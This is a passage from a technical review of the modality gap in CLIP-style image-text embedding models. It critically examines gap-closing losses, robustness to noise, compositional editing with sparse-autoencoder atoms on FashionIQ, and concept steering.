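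Grassucci and colleagues also trained models with a new loss that closes the gap. One added term pulls each matching pair together. Another spreads the midpoints of the pairs over the sphere, so that the embeddings don't all collapse into one place. The results on COCO are:

| Training | Gap | Recall@1 | V-Measure | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's loss, learned temperature | 0.47 | 74.6 | 13.0 | 26.3 |
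| CLIP's loss, fixed temperature | 0.12 | 73.2 | 13.0 | 31.0 |
| New loss | 0.03 | 70.3 | 23.6 | 36.4 |

These results support a weaker conclusion than the shift experiment does. Fixing the temperature removed three quarters of the gap without changing V-Measure, so the distance between the means cannot explain the later rise from 13.0 to 23.6. The new loss also raised the average cosine of matching pairs from 0.63 to 0.77, which could explain the better grouping. Recall fell by 4.3 points compared with CLIP's usual training, although Grassucci and colleagues describe retrieval as preserved.

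Adding a further network that reads an image and a text together and judges whether they match reversed this result. The new loss then did better than CLIP's usual training, with a Recall@1 on COCO of 77.3 compared with 72.5. Such a network can use any information in its inputs, not just cosine similarities, so the best single embeddings for search are not necessarily the best inputs for a later network.

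A smaller distance between the image and text means can also reflect a change of scale. In *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026) kept a trained image-text model fixed and added a small network whose outputs are positive and add up to one. With a linear network, this constraint reduced the distance between the means on COCO from 0.647 to 0.021. But vectors constrained this way can lie much closer to one another than vectors of length one. The distance divided by the spread within each modality fell only from 0.73 to 0.48. Search became slightly worse, with NDCG@10 falling from 0.711 to 0.691 for images and from 0.644 to 0.593 for captions.

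### Does a smaller gap make matches more reliable?

Small changes to a text's wording can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. Chowers and colleagues note that models like CLIP can lose more than 6 percent of their accuracy when one caption template is swapped for another. They define *robustness* as the probability that an input keeps the same nearest neighbour in the other modality when noise is added to that modality's embeddings.

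Their main theorem says that closing the gap increases robustness if the gap is orthogonal to the variation within each modality. Take an image $x$ and two texts, $t_1$ and $t_2$, with their midpoint at $m$. The image is closer to $t_1$ if $(x-m)\cdot(t_1-t_2)$ is positive. Now add noise $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ to the texts, with an average of zero so that the midpoint stays in place. The quantity becomes

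$$(x-m)\cdot(t_1-t_2)+(x-m)\cdot(\eta_1-\eta_2)$$

The first term does not depend on the gap, because the difference between two texts is orthogonal to it. The typical size of the second term is proportional to the distance between $x$ and $m$, which the gap increases.

For example, suppose $x-m$ has length 1, with a component of 0.8 along the gap and 0.6 in other directions. Closing the gap reduces the length to 0.6, which shrinks the effect of the noise by 40 percent. If the noise is normally distributed and the first term originally equals one standard deviation of the noise's effect, the probability of a changed answer falls from 16 to 5 percent.

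The practical method moves the text embeddings towards the image embeddings. Chowers and colleagues first removed from the gap vector any part that lies along the main directions of variation among the texts, so that the shift leaves the rankings unchanged. They then added random noise to the text embeddings of several trained models, 100 times for each gap size. As the gap closed, the models became more robust to noise in zero-shot classification and in choosing answers to questions about pictures, while their accuracy without noise stayed the same. They also became more robust to rounding the embedding entries to a few fixed levels, which can save storage.

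This advantage depends on how a program compares the embeddings. Chowers and colleagues use the distance between them, which gives the same ranking as the dot product for vectors of length one but not for shifted and noisy vectors. For an image $x$, a text $t$, a shift $s$ and noise $\eta$, the dot product of the image with the shifted, noisy text is $x\cdot t+x\cdot s+x\cdot\eta$. The term $x\cdot s$ is the same for every text and the noise term does not contain $s$, so the shift does not improve a ranking by dot product unless the program also rescales the texts afterwards.

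The results for rewording are harder to explain. Chowers and colleagues varied the wording of the possible answers in A-OKVQA, a collection of questions about pictures, and found that accuracy rose considerably as the gap closed. They also found that rewording changes an embedding mostly in directions along which texts already vary and only slightly along the gap, which they acknowledge violates the theory's assumptions. The theory gives no reason to expect any benefit here, because a shift along the gap cannot alter the effect of noise orthogonal to it. The improvement may be real, but it must have another cause, perhaps the small part of the change that does lie along the gap.

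### Adding a text to a picture

Editing an embedding means changing one concept and keeping the rest. Dhimoïla and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a ruby and the text "is not red but blue". The sum of their embeddings should be close to the embedding of a photograph of a sapphire.

Adding a text's embedding to an image's also adds whatever marks it as a text. Suppose the first coordinate stands for "gemstone", the second for "blue" and the third for modality. If the photograph is at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the text at (0, 0.6, −0.8), the sum is (0.6, 0.6, 0). It has both meanings but lies between the images and the texts, where no real embedding would be. Dhimoïla and colleagues therefore add only the text's bimodal atoms. This leaves (0, 0.6, 0) to add, and the new sum is (0.6, 0.6, 0.8), or (0.51, 0.51, 0.69) after rescaling, much closer to the images.

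They tested this on FashionIQ, a collection of clothing photographs. Each example has a source photograph, a text that describes how the desired item differs from it, and a target photograph of that item. The search score is the average of two numbers, the share of queries that rank the target in the top 10 and the share that rank it in the top 50. Each search covered a batch of photographs rather than the whole collection, which makes the target easier to find.

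| Query | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.499 | 0.536 | 0.610 | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.611 |
| Source photograph only | 0.567 | 0.630 | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.686 | 0.683 |
| Photograph + full text | 0.681 | 0.743 | 0.788 | 0.818 | 0.794 | 0.787 |
| Photograph + bimodal atoms of text | 0.683 | 0.750 | 0.790 | 0.820 | 0.812 | 0.798 |

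Combining the photograph and the text helps a lot, but restricting the text to bimodal atoms adds at most 0.018, and only 0.002 in three of the models. We should expect this if the text's unimodal part is mostly an offset, which changes all the photographs' scores by similar amounts.

The restriction has a larger effect on where the query lies. The *out-of-distribution score* applies the same distance test to the queries and to real target photographs, so a score of 0.5 would mean the test cannot distinguish them.

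| | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bimodal atoms only | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

For the smaller CLIP model, the appendix gives 0.63 where the main text gives 0.77, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With either value, the restricted queries are closer to real photographs but still distinguishable from them, so Dhimoïla and colleagues' term "in-distribution" is too strong.

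Part of the improvement may come from making a smaller edit. Removing the unimodal atoms, which include some of the strongest ones, shortens the text vector and keeps the query nearer to the source photograph. The source photograph alone would score about 0.5 as a query. The edit clearly helps, since search is much better with it than with the photograph alone. Shortening the full text vector to the same length would show how much of the change in score is due to length.

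Another control would be to subtract the mean text embedding from the text embedding before adding it. In the gemstone example, where the offset is constant, this gives exactly the same query as masking. If it worked as well as masking on FashionIQ, the edit would not need a dictionary.

The phrase "is not red but blue" also poses a problem, because adding a vector for "blue" does not remove "red" from the photograph's embedding. Removing it would require the phrase's embedding to have a negative component along "red", even though the phrase contains that word. The FashionIQ scores combine all kinds of descriptions, so they don't show whether the method is as good at removing a property as at adding one.

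### Steering a single concept

*Concept steering* edits an embedding with one atom instead of a whole text. For example, one adds some of the "baseball" atom to an embedding to make it more like a picture of baseball. Lee and colleagues report that steering is more effective when separate SAEs are trained on images and texts and their atoms are matched afterwards.

The geometry suggests why this could be true. The image and text atoms for baseball had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Adding one unit of the image atom to an image embedding moves it entirely along the image atom's direction. Adding one unit of the text atom instead moves it 0.58 along that direction and 0.81 at right angles to it, which could change unrelated content. A shared atom halfway between the two would move it 0.89 along that direction and 0.46 at right angles.

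Whether separate atoms appear to work better in a test depends on the measure of success. Suppose the measure is the dot product with the embedding of "a photo of baseball", which contains the text atom with a weight of 0.5. Adding 0.4 of the text atom to an image embedding raises the dot product by 0.20, while adding 0.4 of the image atom raises it by 0.12. The text atom scores higher because it is closer to the sentence's embedding, even if the result looks nothing like the embedding of a baseball photograph. A fairer measure would compare the edited embedding with those of real baseball photographs and check how much its other content has changed.

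Steering could then help to test whether the image atom and the matched text atom really differ. One would edit the same image embeddings with each atom, by equal amounts. If both edits brought the embeddings equally close to those of real photographs of the concept, the measured angle between the atoms would matter little in practice. Both modalities should be centred first, because otherwise a text atom that contains part of the text offset would do worse for that reason alone.

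### What an edit can prove

An edit can succeed because of how the dictionary describes an embedding, without revealing how the model produced it. Naming the atoms behind a classifier's decision has the same limitation. Kaushik and colleagues' shared dictionary, for instance, gave names such as "blond girl" for their blonde-hair classifier. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the score of a rebuilt embedding is

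$$w\cdot\hat{x}=\sum_k z_k\,(w\cdot d_k)$$

apart from a constant. Any dictionary allows such a breakdown, whatever its atoms mean. The names from the shared dictionary suggest that the classifier associates blonde hair with women, but to test this one would have to intervene. One could remove the "blond girl" direction from the original embeddings of portraits and check whether the classifier then misses more blonde women than blond men.

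Even that test would concern the classifier, not the image encoder. The embedding is CLIP's final output, and search and zero-shot classification only compare it with other vectors. Adding an amount $\alpha$ of atom $d$ to an image embedding changes its dot product with a text embedding $t$ by exactly $\alpha\,(d\cdot t)$, which we could calculate without running the model. A successful edit shows that moving the embedding along $d$ changes the comparison, but the encoder may never produce such a movement when the picture itself changes.

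Changing the input can test whether the atoms describe something about the encoder or are just a convenient way to search its output. Sonthalia and colleagues did this for number when they subtracted the embeddings of images with two objects from those of similar images with three. FashionIQ could support a similar test of editing because each text comes with a source and a target photograph. Subtracting the source embedding from the target embedding gives the change that the encoder actually makes, and averaging over many pairs with similar descriptions reduces the effect of other differences. If the bimodal part of "is blue" had a high cosine with that average change, the atoms would describe something about the encoder.
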